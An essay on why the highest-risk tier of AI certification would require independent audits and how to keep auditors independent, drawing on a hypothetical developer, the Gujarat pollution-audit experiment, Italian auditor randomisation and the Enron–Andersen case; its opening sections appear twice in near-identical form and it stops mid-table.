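# Independent audits for the highest-risk AI: why certification would require them and what keeps them independent

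## What an independent audit is and why a top risk tier would demand one

In an independent audit of an AI company, an outside party with no stake in the result checks the company's systems, practices or claims against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Independent auditors already examine company accounts, aircraft makers and food suppliers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for audits of the leading developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains.

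Some laws and certification schemes sort AI into tiers by how much harm a failure could do. At the lower tiers, a scheme can accept a developer's own statement that it follows the rules. The top tier, called "critical", "systemic-risk" or "frontier" depending on the scheme, covers companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws usually define this tier by computing power and sometimes by revenue. A false statement at this level could do the most damage, so it is the natural place to ask for an independent audit.

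### Audits, evaluations and certificates

Larkfield, an invented developer, trains a large general-purpose model called Heron and sells access to it. Larkfield's staff ask Heron 500 questions about growing dangerous pathogens and count the useful answers. This is an evaluation, which means a measurement of what a model or a safeguard does.

An audit starts from a requirement that someone wrote down beforehand. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard vocabulary, defines an audit as obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils specified requirements. Suppose Larkfield has a written rule against releasing a model that answers more than five of the 500 questions. As well as the number of questions answered, an auditor would consider whether the questions measure the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge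 of textbook microbiology, whether staff tested the version on sale, and whether anyone applied the rule before release.

Certification is a further step, which ISO describes as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. In accreditation, a separate body, usually the national accreditation body, checks the certifier. According to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, certifiers of management systems can choose whether to seek accreditation, so a certificate on Larkfield's website might come from a firm that nobody has checked.

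People in the field also classify reviews as first-, second- or third-party, but they define these terms differently. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, a first-party review is one by Larkfield itself or by a consultant under its control. A second-party review comes from someone with a user's interest in Heron, such as a hospital that wants to buy it; the definition also covers consumer groups and regulators. A third-party reviewer is independent of Larkfield and has no user's interest in Heron. *Assessing AI* (Bogen 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, instead uses "second party" to mean a reviewer with a contract with the auditee, the company under audit. Under that definition, an auditor whom Larkfield pays is a second party, even if the auditor is scrupulous.

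Bogen prefers to speak of low, medium and high independence. Self-assessment has low independence. Most paid outside reviews have medium independence, but they vary a good deal, and two examples from hiring-software companies show how much the contract terms matter. HireVue hired the audit firm ORCAA, required readers to accept a legal agreement to see the report, and did not say how much it had influenced the wording. Pymetrics let academic researchers publish their contract, protocol and budget. It paid their university through a research grant before the results came in, and could withhold proprietary information but not findings. Other scholars still criticised the conflict of interest.

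The most independent reviewers are mostly journalists, academics and advocacy groups, who choose their own questions and publish what they like. They usually see only the public product, and only after release. Under voluntary arrangements, reviewers tend to get more access by giving up some independence. Larkfield, for example, opens its files to people it has agreed terms with. A legal requirement can give reviewers access with less loss of independence. When Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice in 2022, it had to hire an outside reviewer for its compliance reports. Meta could propose a name, but the government could object and ask a court to choose, and the settlement listed the information Meta had to hand over. This is one of the better arguments for requiring audits in a top tier rather than just encouraging them.

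### The four domains

A broad audit of Larkfield would cover four domains.

| Domain | What the auditor checks | A claim Larkfield might make |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Whether the model behaves dangerously or helps people do serious harm | "Heron refuses to help with biological weapons, even when users try hard to trick it." |
| Fairness | Whether the system treats groups of people unequally | "Heron scores equally qualified job applicants alike, whatever their sex or ethnicity." |
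| Security | Whether anyone could steal or tamper with the model or its data | "No single employee can copy Heron out of our data centre." |
| Governance | Who decides, and whether the company follows its stated rules | "Our safety committee saw the test results before release and could have stopped it." |

Three of these are well established in the proposals for frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and harms that emerge from use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They treat governance as one of the perspectives from which to assess all four, and they do not list fairness.

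The case for adding fairness has to come from elsewhere. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), which uses fairness as its case study, found that developers often assess their own systems, that no independent party validates the results, and that third-party certification remains limited. Outside testing can also miss problems. Bogen points out that a system can pass statistical tests for bias and still reach its conclusions through stereotypes that only someone with inside access would notice. Neither point shows that fairness belongs in the top tier in particular, but the breadth of Heron's use might. If thousands of employers, lenders and clinics build on Heron, a small skew in it reaches all of them. However, much of the unfairness people meet will still arise in the products built on Heron, which an audit of Larkfield would not cover.

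### The argument for the requirement

The reasoning behind a compulsory audit can be set out in four steps:

1. Larkfield gains from a favourable claim about Heron, whether or not the claim is true.
2. Outsiders cannot check the claim, because the evidence is confidential.
3. If the claim is false, the harm may be severe, and much of it will fall on people who are neither Larkfield nor its customers.
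4. So the claim deserves belief only if someone without Larkfield's interest has seen the evidence.

Companies ordinarily "write their own tests and they grade themselves", said Rumman Chowdhury, who then led the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, at a workshop reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). A company can do that in good faith and still pick the methods most likely to make it look good. Brundage and colleagues add that commercial deadlines pressure safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early, and that close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts.

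Larkfield should probably publish more, which would narrow the gap described in step 2 but, at the frontier, leave much of it in place. A full description of Heron's misuse filters would help people get around them, and a detailed account of how Heron might assist a weapons programme would itself be hazardous. Some models are never released, so the public cannot test them.

The argument depends most on step 3, which is a judgement about what could happen. Other industries mostly introduced similar requirements only after a disaster. The United States began requiring approval of new drugs before sale only after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Anyone who doubts that a general-purpose model could cause harm on that scale or larger will find the rest of the argument weak.

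Step 4 concerns belief, which is not enough to justify requiring audits. But a scheme that certifies Larkfield also endorses the company's claim, so it should not certify a claim that nobody has reason to believe. Competition is another reason to require audits. If they are voluntary, careful developers pay for them while careless ones make the same claims for free, and the public stays exposed to whichever company is weakest on safety. Brundage and colleagues use this point to argue for wide participation. It also seems to me to be the reason audits should be a rule rather than just a good practice.

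## What an independent audit is and why a top risk tier would demand one

In an independent audit of an AI company, an outside party with no stake in the result systematically checks the company's systems, practices or claims against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Independent auditors already examine company accounts, aircraft makers and food suppliers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for audits of the leading AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains.

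Some laws and certification schemes sort AI into tiers by how much harm a failure could do. At the lower tiers, a developer's own statement that it follows the rules can be enough. The top tier, called "critical", "systemic-risk" or "frontier" depending on the scheme, covers companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws usually define this tier by computing power and sometimes by revenue. A false statement could do the most damage at this tier, so the case for requiring an independent audit is strongest there.

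### Audits, evaluations and certificates

Suppose a developer called Larkfield trains a large general-purpose model, Heron, and sells access to it. Larkfield's staff ask Heron 500 questions about growing dangerous pathogens and count the useful answers. This is an evaluation, which measures what a model or a safeguard does.

An audit starts from a requirement written beforehand. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by two international standards bodies, defines an audit as obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils specified requirements. Suppose Larkfield has a written rule that it will not release a model that answers more than five of the 500 questions. Besides the number of answers, an auditor would examine whether the questions measure the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of textbook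 microbiology, whether the version that staff tested is the version on sale, and whether anyone applied the rule before release.

Certification is a further step, which ISO describes as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. In accreditation, a separate body, usually the national accreditation body, checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. ISO's *How to become a certification body* explains that a certifier of management systems decides for itself whether to seek accreditation. A certificate on Larkfield's website might therefore come from a firm that no accreditation body has checked.

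People in the field also classify reviews by party, but they define the parties differently. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, a first-party review is one by Larkfield itself or by a consultant under its control. A second-party review comes from someone with a user's interest in Heron, such as a hospital that wants to buy it, a consumer group or a regulator. A third-party reviewer is independent of Larkfield and has no user's interest in Heron. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, follows a different usage, in which a "second party" is a reviewer who has a contract with the auditee (the company under audit). An auditor whom Larkfield pays is a second party under that usage, no matter how scrupulous the auditor is.

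Bogen prefers to describe audits as having low, medium or high independence. Self-assessments have low independence, and most paid outside reviews have medium independence, though these vary a good deal with the contract. The hiring-software company HireVue hired the audit firm ORCAA and required readers to accept a legal agreement to see the report, which did not state how much HireVue had influenced the wording. Another hiring company, pymetrics, let academic researchers publish their contract, protocol and budget. It paid their university through a research grant before the results were known, and it could withhold proprietary information but not findings. Other scholars still criticised the apparent conflict of interest.

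Highly independent reviewers are mostly journalists, academics and advocacy groups, who choose their own questions and publish what they like. They usually see only the public product, and only after release. Under voluntary arrangements, reviewers therefore tend to give up some independence to get more access, since Larkfield opens its files to people with whom it has agreed terms. A legal requirement can give them access with less loss of independence. When Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice in 2022, it had to engage an outside reviewer for its compliance reports. Meta could propose a name, but the government could object and ask a court to pick someone else, and the settlement listed the information Meta had to hand over. This is one of the better reasons for a top tier to require audits rather than merely encourage them.

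### The four domains

A broad audit of Larkfield would cover safety, fairness, security and governance.

| Domain | What the auditor checks | A claim Larkfield might make |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Whether the model behaves dangerously or helps people do serious harm | "Heron refuses to help with biological weapons, even when users try hard to trick it." |
| Fairness | Whether the system treats groups of people unequally | "Heron scores equally qualified job applicants alike, whatever their sex or ethnicity." |
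| Security | Whether anyone could steal or tamper with the model or its data | "No single employee can copy Heron out of our data centre." |
| Governance | Who decides, and whether the company follows its stated rules | "Our safety committee saw the test results before release and could have stopped it." |

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of frontier AI developers examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and harms that arise from use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They do not list fairness, and they treat governance as a way of looking at all four areas.

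The case for adding fairness to the top tier has to come from elsewhere. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), which uses fairness as its case study, found that developers often assess their own systems without independent validation, and that third-party certification remains limited. Testing from outside can also miss problems because, as Bogen points out, a system can pass statistical tests for bias and still reach its conclusions through stereotypes that its outputs do not reveal. Neither point shows that fairness belongs in the top tier in particular, but the breadth of a system's use might. If thousands of employers, lenders and clinics build on Heron, a small skew in Heron reaches all of them. But much of the unfairness people encounter will arise in those organizations' own products, which an audit of Larkfield would not cover.

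### The argument for the requirement

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Larkfield gains from a favourable claim about Heron, whether or not the claim is true.
2. Outsiders cannot check the claim, because the evidence is confidential.
3. If the claim is false, the harm may be severe, and much of it will fall on people who are neither Larkfield nor its customers.
4. So the claim deserves belief only if someone without Larkfield's interest has seen the evidence.

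Premise 1 applies even to companies that act in good faith, because they can still pick the methods most likely to flatter them. At a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of Humane Intelligence, described the ordinary practice: companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Brundage and colleagues add that deadlines pressure safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early, and that close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts.

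Larkfield should probably publish more, which would narrow the gap in premise 2, but a good part of that gap would remain at the frontier. A full description of Heron's misuse filters would help people get around them, and a detailed account of how Heron might assist a weapons programme would itself be hazardous. Some models are also never released, so the public can't test them.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which is a judgement about what could happen. In other industries, requirements for outside checks mostly came after a disaster. The United States began requiring approval of new drugs before sale only after a 1937 medicine, a preparation of sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. Anyone who doubts that a general-purpose model could do at least that much harm will find the rest of the argument weak.

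That conclusion is about belief, and requiring audits takes two further reasons. First, a scheme that certifies Larkfield endorses its claim, so it should not certify what nobody has good reason to believe. Second, if audits are voluntary, careful developers are at a competitive disadvantage because they pay for audits while careless ones make similar claims at less expense, and the public stays exposed to whichever company is least careful.

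In the lower tiers, premise 3 is usually the first to fail. If a small firm's tool for captioning holiday photographs is worse than advertised, customers complain and ask for refunds. Premise 2 often fails too, because buyers can try the tool themselves. Premise 1 holds at every tier, but alone it justifies only the scepticism people have towards any advertisement. Audits are also expensive. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even the lightest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which grade the depth of an audit, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Some systems are harder to place. A modest program that ranks job applicants needs little computing power, but the applicants can't inspect it and are the ones harmed if it is skewed. A scheme that ranks systems by computing power alone would put that program in the bottom tier, even though premise 2 and part of premise 3 hold for it.

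Even at the top, an audit only shifts where trust is needed, because the public reads a conclusion based on facts it cannot see. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult. He also raises a problem with assessing companies that withhold evidence. If the assessor guesses, a developer in worse shape than expected benefits from staying silent. If the assessor assumes the worst, insiders at a well-run company stop taking the rating seriously. Some Google DeepMind staff reacted that way when the ratings project AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security for disclosing little. Assessors would face this choice less often if they had a right of access, with a penalty for companies that refused.

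The developers' own account of outside review starts from a different place. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the industry body for frontier developers describes three uses for it:

- **Confirmation** means checking the company's own work, for instance by rerunning a test in which Heron came out just under a danger threshold.
- **Robustness** means that outsiders apply methods of their own, including attempts to break the safeguards.
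- **Supplementation** means lending the company expertise it lacks, such as biosecurity specialists who help design a test.

The Forum holds that such work complements internal processes and cannot replace them. It excludes auditing and regulatory compliance from its discussion. Confirmation and robustness testing could both supply evidence for an audit. Supplementation could not safely do so if the same people later judged the result, because they would be assessing their own work. The larger difference from an audit is that the Forum's approach lets the developer, which has the interest described in premise 1, decide the timing and depth of the work.

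### One audit or several

Auditing the four domains separately is risky because they overlap. Suppose one team correctly finds that Heron's filters block nearly every request for help with weapons. If someone then steals the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, they can run Heron without the filters, and the safety finding becomes worthless. Thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. Poor governance can also make good testing useless, for example if Larkfield's testers find a serious danger but the release committee never reads their memo.

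Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole company by a part of it. An auditor might examine the public version of Heron while Larkfield's engineers use an internal version with wider permissions. Or the auditor might test a configuration that Larkfield changes the following week.

Fairness is less closely tied to the rest, but a safety fix can still reduce it. Larkfield might tighten a misuse filter after a bad safety result, and a safety team would record an improvement even if the new filter refused harmless questions more often when users wrote in a minority dialect.

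The case for specialists is mostly about skill. Buck Shlegeris separates generating facts, such as trying to break into Larkfield's network, from analysing evidence, such as deciding what all the findings imply about risk. The two jobs call for different people, and he sees little gain in having the network testers work at the organisation that makes the overall assessment. This is a fair criticism of having one firm do everything, but a weaker one of joint coverage, because the proposal he has in mind allows subcontractors under a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole audit. Separate specialists can do the testing as long as one party reads all the results together and has the authority to ask what the separate tests missed.

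### Three other answers

The case for relying on reputation and liability instead of compulsory audits is persuasive for the captioning tool but much less so for Heron. Its supporters argue that Larkfield already has every reason to be careful, since a disaster would lose it customers, bring lawsuits and frighten off insurers. They add that its engineers know Heron better than any visitor will, and that compulsory audits would bring expense and delay. Product testing offers a respectable precedent, as manufacturers pay bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories for certification because buyers avoid goods without it. But reputation depends on information that outsiders lack (premise 2). Courts act after the harm, and the standard of care they would apply to frontier AI remains unsettled. Some insurers have responded to the uncertainty by excluding AI-related harm altogether.

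Others accept all three premises and would have government inspectors do the audits. Inspectors have no client to please, can have legal power to enter, and answer to the public. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have already tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues reply that most governments struggle to hire and keep the experts, that they move too slowly, and that giving one institution primary responsibility for audits would concentrate too much power in it. They want private auditors under public supervision, as in financial auditing. Several of them work at organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they may have an interest in that arrangement. Hiring and speed also depend partly on budgets. Public inspection does not guarantee independence, however.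 Bogen rated the US institute's early testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as only moderately independent, because nobody outside knew the terms.

The strongest current objection to audits is that they give false comfort when standards are not settled. Bogen warns that where no standard exists, the choice of measure can be opaque, arbitrary or open to gaming, and a numerical threshold can lend the result "artificial confidence". When an outside monitor reviewed the lending company Upstart, the two sides reached an impasse over how to determine whether an equally accurate but less discriminatory model existed. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues concede that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier systems, and they warn of an "expectations gap",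 in which the public takes an audit for a guarantee that the auditors never gave.

Some claims can be checked without an outside standard, which partly answers the objection. An auditor with access can establish today whether Larkfield ran the pathogen test before release and on the version it sells. Whether Heron is *safe enough* is a different kind of question, and the objection would fully apply to a certificate that blurred the two.

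### What threatens an auditor's independence

If the public must trust the auditor in place of the developer, the auditor's own interests become the weak point. Accountants have the longest-used map of the problem. IESBA (2025), the board that writes their international ethics code, distinguishes independence of mind, which is judgement free of compromising influence, from independence in appearance, which fails when a reasonable and informed outsider would conclude that someone has compromised the auditor. Its code lists five threats:

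- **Self-interest:** the auditor owns Larkfield shares, or depends on Larkfield's fees.
- **Self-review:** the firm that designed the pathogen test later audits whether the test was adequate.
- **Familiarity:** the lead auditor has worked beside Larkfield's safety team for years, or used to belong to it.
- **Intimidation:** Larkfield hints at a lawsuit, lost access or a replacement if the findings are bad.
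- **Advocacy:** the auditor has promoted Larkfield's position so actively that its objectivity suffers.

An accountant who finds a serious threat to their independence must remove the cause, apply a safeguard that reduces the threat to an acceptable level, or give up the work. One safeguard against familiarity is a cooling-off period, during which a person may not move between auditor and auditee.

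Some of these are harder to handle in AI because the pool of experts is small and many of them hold shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding any direct stake in the company being audited and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They would let people who recently worked there do narrow technical tasks under someone else's lead where a long cooling-off period would leave too few qualified auditors.

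An auditor can also depend on the auditee technically, which the accountants' list does not cover. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes to grade independence on three dimensions, including whether the auditor's tools run on the auditee's family of models and whether the auditee can rewrite the logs. If an auditor used Heron to search Larkfield's records, and Larkfield could edit those records, an ownership register showing no conflicts would do little to establish the auditor's independence.

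Money is the most familiar threat to an auditor's independence and perhaps the hardest to remove. Other professions commonly treat a client as a danger to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a specialist AI auditor could pass that threshold with its first contract. The minimum safeguard is a ban on contingent fees, which depend on what the audit finds. Brundage and colleagues think this is insufficient, because an auditor who receives a fixed fee may still want next year's contract, and Larkfield decides who gets it as long as it picks and pays the auditor.

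## An Indian experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether it matters who picks and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* describes the two-year field experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They changed how some factories got their pollution auditors, left the rest under the old system, and sent separate teams to re-measure pollution in both groups.

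### The old system and the new one

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, a plant with high pollution potential had to hire and pay an audit firm, which visited three times, measured air and water pollutants and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. To safeguard the audits, the rules limited a firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

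These safeguards seem to have done little. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings. A lenient firm could expect repeat business and charge less than honest competitors because it saved the cost of sampling. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

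The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to the audit rule in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
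- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The accuracy bonus differed from the contingent fees that audit codes forbid, because an auditor earned as much for an accurate fail as for an accurate pass.

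### What the auditors reported

The clearest comparison is for particulates, the fine solids and droplets in smoke. At plants under the old system, auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while repeat measurements found 59% above it. Auditors also reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Ordinary measurement error would not produce such a cluster just below the limit.

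Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% across all pollutants. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. At the plants under the new system, 39% of auditors' particulate readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% on re-measurement.

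The effect on pollution is less certain. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' research centre. Most of the fall came from water pollutants and from the dirtiest plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

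The regulator's enforcement practices probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than 50% over the limit. Accurate reports therefore gave the worst polluters a much stronger reason to clean up than they gave marginal violators.

### What a pass is worth

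By a rough calculation from the particulate figures, more than half of the plants that pass break the limit. Out of 100 plants, 59 break the limit and the auditors report 7 of them. The other 52 pass, along with the 41 compliant plants.

| Out of 100 plants | Old system | After an 80% fall in false passes |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant and passed | 41 | 41 |
| In violation but passed | 52 | 10.4 |
| In violation and reported | 7 | 48.6 |
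| Chance that a plant with a pass is in violation | 52/93, or 56% | 10.4/51.4, or 20% |

A neighbour of one of these plants should have put the chance of a violation at 59% before seeing any audit. A pass under the old system should have lowered that estimate only to 56%, so the neighbour would have learned almost nothing from the audit. A pass under the new system would have lowered the estimate to 20%.

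The calculation assumes that the repeat measurements are correct, that compliant plants always pass, and that the share of violators stays at 59%. It also applies the 80% fall, an average over all pollutants, to particulates alone. This may understate the improvement for particulates, since the estimated improvement for air pollutants was larger. The same calculation for all pollutants, where about 44% of readings broke the limits, gives a chance of 34% under the old system and 9% under the new one.

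A pass can also look reliable merely because violations are rare. The old auditors missed 88% of the plants over the particulate limit. If only 5 plants in 100 had been over it and the auditors had missed the same share, a plant that passed would still have had a 4.4% chance of being in violation, compared with 5% before the audit. Anyone who judges an AI audit scheme by how seldom certified companies get into trouble could mistake a low rate of violations for good auditing.

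### Which part did the work

Every plant in the new system got all the changes together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor can take a higher fee and still report false readings if nobody checks them. If plants still hire their own auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with repeat checks. Random assignment fails if the fee is too low to pay for the work.

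Italy introduced random assignment without the other parts of the Indian experiment. A 2011 law replaced local politicians' choice of auditor for their town's accounts with a random draw from a regional list. Towns switched when their auditor's term ran out, so researchers could compare early switchers with late ones. The share of auditors reappointed fell from 57% to 1% or less.

Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that budget surpluses then rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%, largely because towns collected more property tax. The effect was stronger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term and could have hoped for a second. Vannutelli treats this evidence as suggestive, but it supports the worry that the hope of another contract can sway an auditor even when the current fee is fixed.

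Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same law and found that reported surpluses fell, which they interpret as more honest bookkeeping. A statistical test for manipulated figures supports this interpretation in central and southern Italy but shows no effect for the country as a whole. Because the two studies reach the same conclusion from opposite results, readers should be cautious about both. Vannutelli's comparison is probably cleaner because it leaves out the regions that set their own fiscal rules, while Barone and colleagues use two of them as controls. Neither study had an independent re-measurement to show which accounts were true. The Italian studies are therefore good evidence on whether choosing auditors at random breaks their ties to politicians, but much weaker evidence on whether it makes audits more accurate.

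Governments have adopted parts of the Gujarat package. Since 2015, Gujarat has used software to assign auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL gives no figures on audit accuracy since then. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) wrote random assignment into national audit rules, but it left fees to later guidelines, and two clauses still refer to audits that the company assigns. In Italy, large towns regained the power to appoint the head of their audit committee in 2019, so reforms of this kind may need protection from the bodies under audit.

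### How much carries over to AI

*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) cites the Gujarat study to warn that private AI auditors will want repeat business if the companies they audit choose them. The paper also predicts that a private market would build capacity faster and offer a wider range of skills. The Illinois audit mandate lets developers choose and pay their auditor, as Gujarat's plants once did. Reputation may restrain AI auditors more than it restrained Gujarat's, since a few well-known firms have more to lose from a bad report. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets can help in this way, but say recent American experience shows that concentration is not enough without oversight.

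Pooled fees would be the easiest part to copy. Larkfield and its competitors could pay a fixed levy to a public body, which would pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues favour moving to payment models in which auditors don't depend directly on the audited company for money, before the sector grows much further. But if Larkfield still chose the auditor, it could look for a lenient one, whoever paid the fee.

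Repeat checks would work for some AI claims. A second team could ask a stored copy of Heron the same 500 pathogen questions, if Larkfield kept the exact version and gave both teams the same access. This might be easier than re-measuring smoke, which changes from day to day. It is much harder to check a conclusion that Larkfield's safety committee has enough authority, because two competent auditors could reasonably disagree about it.

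Carbon offsets are a closer comparison for audits that rest on judgement. Auditors hired by a project's developer must judge how much pollution the project prevents. Cynthia Giles, who studies these audits, argues that auditors paid by developers may unconsciously interpret evidence in their clients' favour, according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects study finds* (2025). Giles and the legal scholar Cary Coglianese examined 95 registered projects that earlier research had found to overstate their climate benefits. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) cites their work in arguing that financial ties and extensive audit failure undermine the market's claim that audits prove its integrity. Verra's *Beyond the Headlines*, a reply from the registry that listed the projects, rejects the argument that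 auditors hired by developers cannot be independent, and calls it a misunderstanding of how third-party auditing works. Because Giles and Coglianese started from projects with known problems, their sample shows that auditors can approve badly overstated claims, but not how often they do. Assigning auditors at random would not make those claims easier to check.

A repeat check also adds less if it tends to miss the same faults as the original. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* raises this problem for AI auditors built on the same model as the system they audit. Suppose Larkfield's own AI checker and an outside AI auditor each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss a given fault 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 5.5% (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09). Gujarat's repeat checkers used the same methods as the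 auditors, which was reasonable because the main problem there was dishonesty. For AI, a second check may need different methods as well as different people.

Random assignment would be the hardest part to copy because frontier AI has few experts, many with ties to the developers. A draw might have only one or two eligible auditors to choose from, whereas Gujarat had 42 firms at work in the first year and more auditing capacity than the new system needed. New auditors would also need time to learn Larkfield's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need a lot of time to get started, and Vannutelli found larger benefits where the auditors had more expertise. A public body could instead appoint a suitable auditor for several years. This would still take the choice away from Larkfield, but the regulator would have to use its own discretion, which Gujarat's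 software was designed to remove.

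## Enron's auditor and Boeing's in-house certifiers

Gujarat's auditors worked for fees too low to pay for proper sampling, but high fees do not guarantee honest audits either. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid about $1 million a week to its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it declared bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. It had kept billions of dollars of its dealings off its books, and Andersen had approved the accounts.

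### What Andersen sold to Enron

Enron paid Andersen roughly $52 million in 2000, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations report *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Andersen also did internal auditing, the checks a company normally runs on itself, and Enron called the combination "an integrated audit". Robert Jaedicke, a former accounting professor who chaired the board's audit committee for more than ten years, thought it was a benefit that Andersen could help design Enron's most complex transactions from the start.

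Some of those transactions helped bring Enron down. Its chief financial officer set up and ran private investment funds called LJM, which traded with Enron and profited at its expense. A related group of entities, the Raptors, offered Enron protection against losses on its investments, but they drew much of their value from Enron's own shares, so the protection shrank whenever the share price fell. On top of its audit fees, Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on LJM and another partnership, Chewco, and then audited the accounts that depended on those partnerships. To object to the accounting, Andersen's auditors would have had to criticise advice that their colleagues had sold.

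Some people at Andersen did object. In March 2001, at Enron's request, the firm removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from overseeing its Enron work. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, had visited Enron's headquarters shortly before. Enron's directors told the investigators that they knew nothing about Bass's removal or Andersen's many internal doubts. The audit committee reviewed Andersen's independence every year, but hardly any of its members had contact with the firm outside official meetings. When Senator Susan Collins asked Jaedicke at a hearing whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, he replied, "They would not last very long if they did that."

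CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that Berardino dismissed the idea that consulting fees had made Andersen less vigilant. The firm's size partly supports him. Andersen earned more than $8 billion worldwide in 2000, so Enron supplied well under 1% of its income, far below the 10% or 15% at which other professions start to worry. But the partner and the office that served Enron depended on it much more than the firm did, which a firm-wide threshold would not have shown. Banning consulting would not have removed the danger either, because the audit fee alone was worth protecting.

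Andersen's staff had also destroyed Enron documents as the investigations began. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it gave up its licences to audit. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Few auditors have had more reputation to lose than Andersen, so its conduct is a reason to doubt that concern for reputation would make a handful of well-known AI auditors police themselves. Andersen's collapse also left only four very large audit firms, and a regulator can hardly threaten to close one of them when so many companies would struggle to find another auditor.

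### The Sarbanes-Oxley conditions

Three weeks after the subcommittee reported, President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set new rules for listed companies and their auditors. Most of its conditions correspond to threats listed in the accountants' ethics code.

| Condition | Rule | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Banned services | An auditor may not also keep the client's books, design its financial systems, value its assets, run its internal audit or act as its management, among other things. | Self-review |
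| Partner rotation | The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must leave the client after five years. | Familiarity |
| Cooling-off period | A firm may not audit a company if one of the company's top executives or finance officers worked on its audit for that firm in the previous year. | Familiarity |
| Hiring | Independent directors on the audit committee appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. | Self-interest |
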